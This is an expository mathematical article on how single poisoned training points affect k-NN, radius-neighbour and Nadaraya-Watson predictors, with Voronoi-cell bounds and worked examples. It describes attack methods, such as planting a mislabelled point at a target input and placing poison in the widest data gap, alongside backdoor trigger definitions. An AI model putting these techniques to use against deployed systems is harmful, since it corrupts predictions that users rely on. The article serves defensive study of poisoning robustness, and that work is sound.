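# Why nearest-neighbour-like predictors resist single-point poisoning, and when that robustness fails

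## Predictors that answer from nearby examples, and what it means to poison them

Nearest-neighbour methods in machine learning predict the label of a new input from the labels of the most similar training examples. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, list commercial video recommendation, document sorting and anomaly detection among their uses. In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to a system's training data, or alters existing ones, to corrupt its later predictions. Attackers often have the opportunity to do this because many datasets come from online repositories or crowds of contributors. A common intuition is that one malicious example can do little harm to a nearest-neighbour method because it affects only the predictions for inputs near it.

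Some other predictors lack this protection. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the products and predicts the class from the sign of the total. It uses the same weights for every input, and any training example can affect them, so one extreme example may change predictions for inputs far from it. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under stated conditions, adding one example is enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden fault that the attacker can trigger later) in linear models and a common type of neural network.

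Prediction from similar cases is much older than computing. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace it to the *Book of Optics*, in which the 11th-century scholar Alhazen explained how people recognise what they see. Alhazen's version gave no answer if nothing on record was similar enough. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges stated the modern rule mathematically in 1951. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed that, given enough data, copying the label of the single nearest example leads to at most twice the error rate of the best possible classifier.

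### The predictors

A training set $D$ consists of $n$ pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$. Each $x_i$ is a list of numbers that describes an example, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and $y_i$ is its label, which we take to be 0 or 1 to keep the formulas short. The user picks a distance $\rho$, often straight-line (Euclidean) distance, to define what "near" means. The test input $x$ is a new example without a label.

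The k-nearest-neighbour rule, or k-NN, sorts the training points by their distance from $x$ and averages the labels of the closest $k$:

$$\hat\eta_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_{(i)}(x),$$

where $y_{(i)}(x)$ is the label of the $i$-th closest point. As a classifier, the rule outputs 1 if this average is at least one half and 0 otherwise, which amounts to a majority vote. With $k=1$ the rule simply copies the label of the nearest point, and its name is then 1-NN. With more than two classes, the label with the most votes wins.

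The radius-neighbour rule fixes a distance $r$ instead of a number of neighbours. Every training point within $r$ of $x$ has one vote:

$$\hat\eta_r(x)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1\{\rho(x,x_i)\le r\}\,y_i}{\sum_i \mathbf 1\{\rho(x,x_i)\le r\}},$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. If no training point lies within $r$, the fraction has no value and the rule needs a default; Chen and Shah set it to 0.

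A kernel regressor replaces this sharp cut-off with a weight that falls as distance grows. Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson proposed the standard form separately in 1964:

$$\hat\eta_h(x)=\frac{\sum_i K\!\left(\rho(x,x_i)/h\right)y_i}{\sum_i K\!\left(\rho(x,x_i)/h\right)}.$$

The function $K$ is the kernel, and the bandwidth $h$ sets the distance scale over which the weight falls off. The Gaussian kernel, $K(s)=e^{-s^2/2}$, is a popular choice. The radius-neighbour rule is the special case with $K(s)=1$ for $s\le 1$ and $K(s)=0$ for $s>1$. The output is a number between 0 and 1, and a user can keep it as it is or round it to a class.

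Suppose five training points lie on a line at positions 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, with labels 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The test input is 3.2, so its distances from the five points are 2.2, 1.2, 0.8, 1.8 and 5.8.

| Rule | Setting | Training points that count | Average label | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | $k=1$ | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| k-NN | $k=3$ | 2, 4, 5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Radius-neighbour | $r=2.5$ | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.25 | 0 |
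| Nadaraya-Watson, Gaussian | $h=1$ | all five, by weight | 0.48 | 0 |
| Nadaraya-Watson, Gaussian | $h=0.5$ | all five, by weight | 0.83 | 1 |

For the kernel regressor with $h=1$, the weights are 0.089, 0.487, 0.726, 0.198 and about 0.00000005. Only the points at 4 and 9 have label 1, so the prediction is 0.726 divided by the total weight of 1.500. Halving the bandwidth concentrates the weight on the closest point, so the regressor agrees with 1-NN.

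A small $k$, $r$ or $h$ bases the prediction on the examples closest to the input, but exposes it to noise in a few labels. A large value averages out the noise but also counts examples that may have little to do with the input; with $k=n$, every input gets the same answer.

Ties need a convention too. With $r=1.5$, the test input at 3.2 has two neighbours, one of each label, and Chen and Shah resolve such ties in favour of class 1. Two training points may also be the same distance from $x$ and tie for the last place among the $k$ neighbours. Many implementations break such ties at random, which complicates the study of poisoning because a prediction could then change with no attacker involved. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) therefore ranks the training examples in a fixed order, for instance by a cryptographic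 hash of their contents, and breaks every tie by rank.

### Poisoning by one added point

Let $f_D$ be the predictor that a given rule produces from the clean training set $D$. The attacker adds one poison point $p=(x_p,y_p)$, choosing both the input and the label, and the user unknowingly works with $f_{D\cup\{p\}}$ instead. The poison point changes the prediction at $x$ if

$$f_{D\cup\{p\}}(x)\neq f_D(x).$$

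The region of influence of a poison point, written $I(p)$ below, is the set of test inputs where the point can do this. In the five-point example, suppose the attacker adds a point at 3 with label 0. The 1-NN prediction at 3.2 flips from 1 to 0, since the new point is only 0.2 away. The prediction at 8 does not change, because the clean point at 9 is still the nearest.

Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2022), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, define the "influencing region" of a test input as the set of positions where an added point, repeated if necessary, would give that input the attacker's label. Under 1-NN, adding a point with label 0 anywhere between 2.4 and 4 gives the input at 3.2 that label. This region differs from the region of influence, which is the set of inputs that the poison affects.

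Jia and colleagues measure an attack by its poisoning size, the smallest number of examples that one must add, remove or modify to turn the clean dataset into the poisoned one. Adding one point is an attack of size 1. Some attackers can't choose the labels because someone else assigns them. A person who submits a file to a malware database, for example, may have no control over the verdict that antivirus software attaches to it. Security researchers call this kind of poisoning "clean-label". A guarantee against attackers who can choose the labels also covers attackers who can't.

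The definition also requires $k$, $r$ and $h$ to stay fixed when the training data is poisoned. In practice, users often tune $k$ by cross-validation, which splits the training data into groups, predicts each group from the others, and keeps the value of $k$ with the fewest errors. Poisoned data can then alter $k$ itself. Li and colleagues call this indirect influence, and give an example in which a poison point outside the three nearest neighbours of the test input raises the tuned $k$ from 3 to 5 and so flips the prediction. In the table above, a remote poison point that tipped the tuning from $k=1$ to $k=3$ would change the prediction at 3.2 from 1 to 0, although nothing near 3.2 had changed. Tuning on untrusted data therefore lets poison change predictions at distant inputs through the settings rather than through the prediction rule itself, and fixing the settings in advance prevents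 this.

### Three goals

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, divide poisoning into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks.

An indiscriminate attack aims to cause errors on as many ordinary test inputs as possible. If $(x,y)$ is a fresh clean example, the attacker wants $\Pr[f_{D\cup\{p\}}(x)\neq y]$ to be large. NIST (2025) classes these attacks as availability breakdowns because a system that errs often enough is useless. In an early case from 2008, researchers wrote training emails labelled "spam" that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the spam filter began to block legitimate messages.

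In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses one or a few inputs in advance and tries to make the predictor answer them wrongly. Predictions elsewhere should stay the same, if only to avoid attention. Vartanian and colleagues describe a person who inserts manufactured photographs into a face-recognition database so that the system will mistake her for someone else. They formalise the goal with a target pool $\mathcal T$, a list of inputs with the labels the attacker wants them to receive, and score an attack by how many of the inputs receive those labels. An attack is purely targeted when the pool contains one photograph, and gradually becomes indiscriminate as the pool grows to resemble the whole stream of test inputs.

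A backdoor attack involves a trigger, a change that the attacker makes to a test input at the moment of use. Inputs without the trigger get their normal predictions, and inputs with it get the attacker's label. In BadNets, the 2017 work that introduced the idea, the trigger was a small patch in an image. Peinemann and colleagues give a definition that suits mathematical work. Write $\mathrm{patch}(x)$ for the input after the attacker has altered it. The attack succeeds with failure probability $\delta$ if

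$$\Pr\left[f_{D\cup\{p\}}(\mathrm{patch}(x))=y_p\right]\ge 1-\delta$$

for a random clean input $x$, while the error on clean inputs without the trigger stays bounded. Their trigger is the addition of a fixed vector, $\mathrm{patch}(x)=x+\alpha x_p$, which pushes every input by the same amount in the direction of the poison point.

Terminology varies between papers. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) uses "untargeted" for what Cinà and colleagues call "indiscriminate". Jia and colleagues use "data poisoning attack" only for attacks that affect predictions on clean test inputs, and treat backdoors as a separate category, although both kinds of attack tamper with the training set.

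### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker may touch

Vartanian and colleagues study an attacker who knows the training set, the value of $k$ and the distance measure. This attacker knows the entire model, because a nearest-neighbour rule consists only of its stored examples and those settings. With a neural network, someone could know every training example and still not know the trained weights. NIST calls attacks with full knowledge "white-box", attacks with minimal or no knowledge "black-box", and the range of cases in between "gray-box". Few real attackers have full knowledge, but the white-box case is still worth studying because a defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything also holds against any attacker who knows less and has the same powers.

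Peinemann and colleagues assume much less. Their attacker has seen no individual training example, and has only these coarse facts:

- a radius $R$ such that every input lies within distance $R$ of the origin
- the number $n$ of training examples
- the learning algorithm, its settings and the type of model
- the range $[-B,B]$ in which the model's clean outputs fall

For linear regression, the attacker must also be able to query the poisoned model, and for neural networks, the proof requires a bound on how fast the output can change near the poison point. Earlier proofs that one poison point is enough assumed that the attacker knew the exact training data or its exact distribution.

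A targeted attacker must know the test input it is targeting, or at least have a good idea of where it will fall, and Cinà and colleagues warn against expecting attacks built for particular test inputs to carry over to others. An indiscriminate attacker needs to know less about the test inputs. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) concentrates on attackers who see the training data but not the test data, because test data are often proprietary. Such an attacker can still estimate where ordinary test inputs will lie if they come from the same source as the training examples.

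Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the attacker must alter test inputs. In indiscriminate and targeted poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data. A backdoor attacker must also alter each input that is to receive the false label. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training data and test inputs.

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are test inputs that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model already trained on clean data misclassifies them. A backdoor depends on poisoned training data, while an adversarial example does not. Using the same trigger for every input doesn't distinguish a backdoor, because although attackers typically compute a separate adversarial change for each input, researchers have also found universal perturbations, single patterns that cause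 errors when added to most images. Comparing $f_{D\cup\{p\}}(\mathrm{patch}(x))$ with $f_D(\mathrm{patch}(x))$ tests whether the poison contributes, since the second term applies the same trigger to the predictor without the poison point. In the five-point example, an attacker who adds 7 to the input 2 moves it to 9, where 1-NN outputs 1 instead of 0 without any poison point.

### The argument from locality

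With these definitions, the intuition that one poison point is nearly harmless to a local predictor becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A training point affects predictions only for inputs near it.
2. Few test inputs lie near any one point.
3. The attacker cannot move test inputs towards the poison point.
4. Therefore one poison point does little harm.

"Harm" here means extra errors on ordinary test inputs. A poison point can turn a correct prediction into an error only inside its region of influence, so

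$$\text{increase in error rate}\;\le\;\Pr[x\in I(p)],$$

where $x$ is a random test input. Premise 1 confines $I(p)$ to the surroundings of the poison point, and premise 2 makes it improbable that a test input falls there. Premise 3 ensures that the $x$ in the formula is a clean input, drawn without regard to where the poison lies. For an attacker who can add a trigger vector $t$, the probability that matters is $\Pr[x+t\in I(p)]$ instead. The sections that follow test the premises, starting with how far the influence of one training point extends under a nearest-neighbour rule.

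## The region one training point controls in a nearest-neighbour rule

Under 1-NN, each training point supplies the label for every input that lies closer to it than to any other training point. This set of inputs is the point's Voronoi cell. For training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the cell of $x_i$ is

$$V_i=\{x:\rho(x,x_i)\le\rho(x,x_j)\text{ for every }j\}.$$

With Euclidean distance, the inputs closer to $x_i$ than to $x_j$ lie on one side of a flat boundary halfway between the two points. The cell of $x_i$ is the intersection of $n-1$ such half-spaces, so in two dimensions the cells are convex polygons that tile the plane. They overlap only along their shared edges, where the tie-breaking rule determines the prediction. Cells on the outside of the data extend to infinity, which matters when an attacker can move test inputs with a trigger.

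When an attacker adds a poison point $p=(x_p,y_p)$, the inputs closer to $x_p$ than to every clean training point form a new cell, $V(p)$. Every other input keeps its old nearest neighbour and therefore its old prediction. Inside the new cell every input gets the label $y_p$, which makes a difference only where the clean rule gave another label. So

$$I(p)=\{x\in V(p): f_D(x)\neq y_p\}\subseteq V(p).$$

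The poison point therefore has no effect outside its cell, so Premise 1 of the argument from locality holds exactly for 1-NN. Whether Premise 2 holds depends on the cell's mass, $\mu(V(p))$, where $\mu$ is the distribution of clean inputs. This mass is the probability that a random clean test input falls in the cell, and the poison point cannot raise the error rate by more than that probability.

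### Splitting a gap

In one dimension the cell is easy to compute. Let $a$ and $b$ be neighbouring training points a distance $g$ apart, and put the poison point at $x_p$ between them. Its cell runs from the midpoint on the left, $(a+x_p)/2$, to the midpoint on the right, $(x_p+b)/2$, and has length

$$\frac{x_p+b}{2}-\frac{a+x_p}{2}=\frac{b-a}{2}=\frac{g}{2}.$$

Moving the poison point within the gap moves the cell but does not change its length.

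A poison point's position within a gap can still affect how much harm it does. The five training points from before are at 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, with labels 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The gap between 5 and 9 has length 4, so any point added inside it gets a cell of length 2. Without poison, inputs between 5 and 7 get label 0 and inputs between 7 and 9 get label 1. A poison point with label 1 just to the right of 5 has a cell that covers almost exactly the stretch from 5 to 7, so it flips the labels of nearly all the inputs there. If the same point is just to the left of 9, it flips almost no labels, because nearly all the inputs in its cell already had label 1.

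If $n$ training inputs fall uniformly on the interval from 0 to 1, a poison point placed without looking at them captures a cell about $1/n$ long on average. The nearest training input on each side is typically about $1/n$ away, so the surrounding gap is about $2/n$ long, and the poison point captures half of it. This gap is about twice the average gap of $1/(n+1)$ because the poison point is more likely to land in a wide gap than in a narrow one.

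### A poison point drawn like the clean data

The figure of roughly $1/n$ does not depend on working in one dimension. Suppose that the poison input is an independent draw from the clean distribution and that the attacker controls only the label. A crowd worker who receives a random image and deliberately mislabels it is in this position. The poisoned training set then contains $n+1$ inputs, all drawn in the same way, and (ties aside) exactly one of them is nearest to a random test input. By symmetry each is equally likely to be that one, so

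$$\mathbb E[\mu(V(p))]=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

*On the measure of Voronoi cells* (Devroye, Györfi and colleagues, 2015) uses the same symmetry in another form: the masses of all the cells add up to 1 and have equal expectations. The argument holds for any distance measure, any number of dimensions and any distribution without ties. It still holds if the attacker chooses the label after studying the whole training set, because labels don't affect the cells.

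With 50,000 training examples, the poison point is expected to be the nearest neighbour of 0.002% of test inputs, or an average of 0.2 inputs in a test set of 10,000.

Devroye and colleagues show that this small average does not conceal a few enormous cells when the sample is large, assuming that the inputs have a probability density. They fix one training point at a location $x$, draw the others at random, and multiply the mass of the fixed point's cell by $n$. As $n$ grows, the distribution of this product approaches that of a random variable $Z$ with mean 1. For almost every $x$ where data occur, the distribution of $Z$ depends only on the number of dimensions $d$. Cells in sparse regions take up more space, but test inputs are also sparser there, and the two effects cancel out.

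| Dimensions | Mean of $Z^2$ | Standard deviation of $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.179 | 0.42 |

In one dimension, $Z$ is the average of two independent exponential variables with mean 1, one for the gap on each side, so a cell has more than three times the average mass with probability $7e^{-6}$, or about 1.7%. For any $d$, Devroye and colleagues show that $\mathbb E[e^{sZ}]\le 1/(1-s)$ for $0<s<1$, which implies $\Pr[Z\ge t]\le t\,e^{1-t}$ for $t>1$. The probability that a cell has at least ten times the average mass is therefore at most about 0.12%. They also prove that the variance of $Z$ is at most $6(3/4)^{d/2}$, so cells become more equal in mass as $d$ grows.

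This last result holds $d$ fixed and lets $n$ go to infinity, so it offers little reassurance about high-dimensional data, where no real dataset is large enough to be near the limit. Devroye and colleagues also show that the diameter of a typical cell shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$. Halving it therefore takes $2^d$ times as much data, which is four times as much in the plane and about a million times as much in 20 dimensions. A cell may contain very few test inputs and still stretch across much of the dataset, so those inputs can be far from the cell's training point and simply have no other training point nearer.

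### A location chosen without seeing the data

Most attackers can choose the input as well as the label. Suppose the attacker picks a location $z$ knowing the clean distribution, perhaps perfectly, but without seeing the training sample. The symmetry argument no longer applies, because $z$ is not drawn at random like the other training points.

In 1977, Charles Stone proved that k-NN approaches the best possible error rate for every distribution, provided that $k$ grows with $n$ but more slowly. His proof had to limit how many predictions a small set of badly behaved training points could sway, a problem much like poisoning. Stone's geometric lemma provides that limit, and *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (Collins, Kumari and Pestov, 2020) states it for an arbitrary fixed point, the form that suits a poison point. For a single neighbour, given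 any finite set of points in $d$-dimensional Euclidean space and any further location $z$, at most $\gamma_d$ of the points are closer to $z$ than to every other point in the set, where $\gamma_d$ depends only on $d$.

The proof covers the space with cones that have their tips at $z$, each so narrow that any two directions inside it differ by at most 60°. Let $\gamma_d$ be the number of cones this takes. In each cone, mark the point closest to $z$. Now consider an unmarked point $u$ and the marked point $v$ in the same cone. Write $a$ for the distance from $u$ to $z$, and $b$ for the distance from $v$ to $z$, so that $b<a$ (again ignoring ties). The angle $\theta$ between them, seen from $z$, is at most 60°, so its cosine is at least one half, and the law of cosines gives

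$$\|u-v\|^2=a^2+b^2-2ab\cos\theta\le a^2-b(a-b)<a^2.$$

So $u$ is closer to $v$ than to $z$. Only the marked points can have $z$ as their nearest neighbour, and each cone contains at most one marked point.

To turn this count into a probability, add the test input $X_0$ to the $n$ training inputs. All $n+1$ are independent draws from the same distribution, so exchanging $X_0$ with any of the others leaves every probability unchanged. The chance that $X_0$ falls in the poison point's cell is therefore the average, over all $n+1$ draws, of the chance that a draw is closer to $z$ than to any other draw:

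$$\mathbb E[\mu(V(p))]=\frac{1}{n+1}\,\mathbb E\big[\#\{i: z\text{ is the nearest neighbour of }X_i\}\big]\le\frac{\gamma_d}{n+1}.$$

There is a second route to this bound, and it reveals which locations are good for the attacker. Around a test input $x$, draw the ball that just reaches $z$, and let $M$ be its mass. The poison point captures $x$ if none of the $n$ training inputs lies in the ball, which happens with probability $(1-M)^n$. A lemma in *The limit distribution of the maximum probability nearest neighbor ball* (2018), also based on covering space with cones, limits how often the ball can be nearly empty: $\Pr[M\le a]\le\gamma_d\,a$ for every $a$ between 0 and 1. Averaging over test inputs gives

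$$\mathbb E[(1-M)^n]=\int_0^1 n(1-a)^{n-1}\Pr[M\le a]\,da\le\gamma_d\int_0^1 n\,a(1-a)^{n-1}\,da=\frac{\gamma_d}{n+1}.$$

The attacker should look for a location that many test inputs can reach through almost empty balls. Ordinary locations do not have this property. Devroye and colleagues prove that for almost every location within the data, $\Pr[M\le a]$ is close to $a$ when $a$ is small, so the expected mass of the cell approaches $1/n$, with no factor of $\gamma_d$. If the dimension is fixed and there is enough data, a blind attacker therefore gains almost nothing by choosing the input rather than drawing it at random, unless the chosen location is exceptional.

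The bound weakens as the dimension $d$ increases because $\gamma_d$ grows. Two cones are enough on a line and six in the plane, but the standard estimate for $d$ dimensions is about $4.87^d$. A sharper count is possible. If two points both have $z$ as their nearest neighbour, the side joining them is the longest in the triangle they form with $z$, so their directions from $z$ differ by more than 60°. The number of such points therefore cannot exceed the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions, 240 in eight and 196,560 in 24. With 50,000 training examples, the bound on the captured share is 0.48% in eight dimensions, but in 24 it exceeds 100% and is useless.

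In *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, Xia and Klusowski (2026) bound a similar count for synthetic training examples and reduce the exponential factor to $(3/2)^d$ for a single neighbour. For images with 784 pixels, that factor is still about $10^{138}$. In infinitely many dimensions, no constant bound holds. Collins and colleagues reproduce an example by David Preiss in which k-NN ends up predicting class 0 everywhere, however much data it has, even though class 1 has positive probability and every label is correct.

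When the bound is useless, a damaging location may exist, but need not. A simple arrangement shows how extra dimensions can help an attacker. Each axis has two points, one on either side of the origin at distance 1, which makes $2d$ points in all. Every point is at least $\sqrt2$ from the others, so a poison point at the origin is nearest to all of them. High-dimensional datasets can come surprisingly close to this pattern, with the data mean in place of the origin, as the section on high-dimensional data explains.

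Ties can also undermine the lemma when the distance measure is not Euclidean. Collins and colleagues consider a set of points that are all at distance 1 from one another and from another point $x$. If ties go to $x$, it is the nearest neighbour of every point in the set. In $d$-dimensional Euclidean space, at most $d+1$ points can be equally far from one another, but distances that take few values, such as the number of questionnaire answers on which two people differ, constantly produce ties. A rule that broke ties in favour of the newest example would let a newly added poison point control far more than its share of predictions.

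### An attacker who sees the data

The proof for the blind attacker swaps the test input with training inputs. This step fails if the attacker sees the training inputs before choosing $z$, because $z$ then depends on them but not on the test input. This attacker can search for the largest region without training inputs.

On a line with uniform data, the longest of the $n+1$ gaps has expected length

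$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac{1}{n+1}\right),$$

which is roughly $(\log n)/n$. For $n=50{,}000$ the sum in brackets is about 11.4. A poison point in the longest gap captures half of it, or about 0.011% of test inputs, which is 5.7 times the share of a randomly drawn point.

In the plane, too, the largest cell exceeds the average cell by a factor of order $\log n$. *The Prophet and the Voronoi Diagram* (2026) proves that, for $n$ uniform points in the unit square, the largest cell has area above $12(\log n)/n$ with probability at most $1/n^2$. A large cell must contain an input far from its training point, and the disc centred on that input with the training point on its edge has no other training point inside it. A random sample of $n$ points is very unlikely to leave such a large disc empty anywhere in the square. This argument doesn't depend on how the cell's training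 point was chosen, so it also covers a poison point that the attacker places after studying the data. For $n=50{,}000$ the bound is 0.26% of test inputs, but the constant 12 is loose and the true figure is probably much lower.

*The Voronoigram* (2022) extends the result to $d$ dimensions. Under a regularity condition on the distribution, every cell has volume at most $C(\log n+\log(1/\delta))/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $C$ does not depend on $n$. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, assumes only that no single input value has positive probability. He shows that the mass of the largest cell then goes to zero as the sample grows, but gives no rate. The proof also works for an added point. So for fixed $d$ and a large enough dataset, an attacker who adds one point can affect only a small share of ordinary test inputs,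 even if they know every training example. The dataset size required depends heavily on $d$.

Attackers who also know the test inputs can do better. Vartanian and colleagues define an influencing region for each target. Under 1-NN, this region is a ball centred on the target, with a radius equal to the distance to its nearest clean neighbour. One poison point flips every target whose ball contains it, unless the target already had the attacker's label. The best attack therefore places the point where the most balls overlap.

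Vartanian and colleagues prove that finding this point is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This hardness is not a reliable defence, because it comes from high dimensions. An algorithm from 1995 solves the problem in time proportional to about $n^{d+1}$, which is manageable when the dimension $d$ is 2 or 3. An attacker can also settle for a good point instead of the best one. In tests with ten targets and between 8 and 128 training points, the best single poison point gave the attacker's label to an average of 2.7 targets in two dimensions and all ten in 32 dimensions, a steep increase. These training sets are tiny, so the result has little bearing on what one point could do to a large low-dimensional dataset.

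### One chosen input

All the favourable results so far limit how many predictions change, but they don't protect any particular prediction. Suppose an attacker wants 1-NN to give one input $x^*$ the wrong label $y_p$, and adds the training point $p=(x^*,y_p)$. If no clean training point is an exact copy of $x^*$, then $p$ is the nearest neighbour of $x^*$, at distance zero, and 1-NN returns $y_p$. This is true in any number of dimensions and however large $n$ is.

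This is compatible with an expected share of $1/(n+1)$ because the two results assume different orders of events. In the bounds on mass, the attacker places the poison point first, and the test input then arrives at random and is unlikely to land in that point's cell. In a targeted attack, the test input comes first, and the attacker places the poison point so that its cell contains that input. 1-NN is therefore robust in the aggregate, at least in low dimensions, because each poison point changes few predictions, but it has no pointwise robustness, because for any given test input some poison point can change the prediction.

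More data help only against attackers who are unsure of their target. The poison point must be closer to $x^*$ than the nearest clean example is, and that example's distance from $x^*$ shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions. An attacker trying to fool a face-recognition system, for example, cannot know exactly which pixels the camera will record. In a low-dimensional space, a dense enough database would make a near miss useless, but in a high-dimensional space the distance hardly shrinks as data are added, so even a rough guess at the target may be good enough.

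The clean data can counter a poison point placed at $x^*$ only if $x^*$ already appears in the training set. The poison point then ties with the existing copies at distance zero, and the tie-breaking rule decides the prediction. Devroye describes Stone's proposal to return the most common label among all the training points that tie for nearest. Under this rule, an input with ten identical, correctly labelled copies in the training set would withstand a single poison point. This changes very little for data such as photographs, where exact repeats are rare. k-NN extends the vote to neighbours that are merely close, and it can guarantee some individual predictions, as the section on voting explains.

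The small share of affected inputs can also understate the harm, because it is measured under the clean distribution and the attacker may control how often the chosen input arrives. A malicious file that a poisoned detector accepts as safe is a single point in input space, but its author can send it to a million computers. The detector is wrong each time, while its error rate on an ordinary test set barely changes.

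### Comparison with honest mistakes

Training labels contain errors even without an attacker, and 1-NN copies them. Even so, Cover and Hart's *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (1967) shows that as the training set grows, the error rate of 1-NN approaches a limit of at most $2R^*(1-R^*)$, slightly less than double the best possible rate $R^*$. Their proof assumed some smoothness in the distribution, but Devroye later gave two short proofs that don't need this assumption.

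Suppose each input has one true label and annotators independently record the wrong one with probability $q$. With enough data, a test input and its nearest neighbour have the same true label, so the prediction is wrong only if the annotator mislabelled that neighbour. The error rate, measured against the true labels, therefore approaches $q$. In *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025) call this error rate the "clean" classification error. They use 1-NN as a classic example of "tempered" overfitting, in which a predictor reproduces the noise in its training data but its error grows only in proportion to the amount of noise.

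A poison point drawn at random from the clean distribution does about as much damage as one accidental label error. If 1% of 50,000 training labels are wrong, those 500 labels cause an error rate of about 1%, or 0.002 percentage points each, and the poison point adds roughly another 0.002. An attacker limited to such points would need about 500 of them to match the damage from the existing label errors, so an operator who tolerates 1% label noise has little reason to fear one such point.

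An honest labelling error falls on a random example, which has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being the nearest neighbour of a particular test input. An attacker who knows the input can make sure that the mislabelled example is its nearest neighbour. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, remarked that the nearest neighbour may be said to contain half the classification information in an infinite sample. 1-NN does not use the other half, so an attacker who can plant a single label next to the target does not have to outweigh any of the other 50,000.

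## Kernel regressors with a small bandwidth: in what sense influence decays

Under 1-NN a single training point decides each prediction. A kernel regressor gives every training point a share in the prediction, and the share shrinks with distance. For the Nadaraya-Watson average, the effect of one poison point has an exact formula. At a test input $x$, let $W=\sum_i K(\rho(x,x_i)/h)$ be the total weight of the clean training points, $K_p$ the weight of the poison point and $f(x)$ the clean prediction. The clean labels, each multiplied by its weight, add up to $Wf(x)$, so the poisoned prediction is $(Wf(x)+K_py_p)/(W+K_p)$. Subtracting $f(x)$ gives

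$$f_{D\cup\{p\}}(x)-f_D(x)=\frac{K_p}{W+K_p}\,\bigl(y_p-f(x)\bigr).$$

The fraction is the poison point's share of the total weight, and the bracket is the gap between its label and the clean prediction. If all labels lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 1, so the prediction moves by at most the poison point's share.

Close to the poison point, a smaller bandwidth makes the damage worse. In the five-point example, the poison point is at 3 with label 0. For a test input at 3.2 and $h=1$, the poison point has 40% of the weight, and the prediction falls from 0.48 to 0.29. With $h=0.5$, it has 73% of the weight, and the prediction falls from 0.83 to 0.22.

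The Gaussian kernel never reaches zero, so a poison point changes every prediction that does not already equal its label, if only in the hundredth decimal place. Taken literally, its region of influence is almost the whole input space. Premise 1 of the argument from locality survives only with a tolerance: few inputs see their prediction move by more than some chosen $\varepsilon$. Rounding to classes brings back a region with sharp edges. A poison point with label 1 flips an input from class 0 to class 1 exactly when

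$$K_p\ge(1-2f(x))\,W.$$

If the clean prediction at a location is 0, the poison point's weight there must be at least the combined weight of all the clean points, but a tenth of that is enough if the clean prediction is 0.45.

### Narrower and taller

Suppose clean training points with label 0 sit at every whole number on a long line, and the attacker adds one point with label 1. For any bandwidth of 1 or more, $W$ is nearly constant at about $2.51h$. The table shows how much the added point changes the prediction.

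| Distance from the poison point | Change with $h=2$ | Change with $h=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.166 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.108 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.0000007 | 0.024 |
| 20 | below $10^{-22}$ | 0.005 |
| Total over the line | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The smaller bandwidth makes the bump about a fifth as wide and more than four times as high, so the area under it hardly changes. With $n$ training points on the line, the average change over all test inputs is $0.88/n$ for one bandwidth and $0.97/n$ for the other.

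As $h$ shrinks towards zero, the total on this line drops to 0.5, because the poison point gets half of one gap, as under 1-NN. This drop is specific to evenly spaced data, which have no wide gaps. If the poison input is drawn independently from the clean distribution, the symmetry argument for Voronoi cells also applies to shares of the weight, so the poison point's expected share is exactly $1/(n+1)$ for every bandwidth and every kernel that is positive everywhere.

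An attacker who picks the location without seeing the sample does about as well, if the data are dense there. In $d$ dimensions, the total clean weight near the poison point is roughly $n\,\mu(x)\,h^d$ times a kernel-dependent constant, where $\mu(x)$ is now the density of the data at $x$. In a region with half the density, the bump is twice as high but half as many test inputs fall under it, so the average effect over test inputs is again about $1/n$.

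Shrinking the bandwidth therefore doesn't reduce the average change, and it increases both the largest change and the average squared change. The largest change, at the poison point, scales as $1/(nh^d)$. The average squared change is the square of the height times the width, or about $1/(n^2h^d)$. On the line of whole numbers, it is four times as large with $h=2$ as with $h=10$. A small bandwidth does confine the change to a smaller region, so inputs a few bandwidths away are safe for practical purposes. This helps if the attacker doesn't know which inputs matter, but an attacker who does know can put the poison point near them, where a small bandwidth makes the change larger.

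### Relative and absolute distance

The calculation so far assumed clean data on all sides. Two methods, both called kernel regression, behave in opposite ways away from the data.

Nadaraya-Watson weights are normalised, so only their ratios count. Suppose the nearest clean point is at distance $a$ from the test input and the poison point at distance $b$. With a Gaussian kernel the ratio of their weights is

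$$\frac{K_p}{K_1}=\exp\!\left(\frac{a^2-b^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

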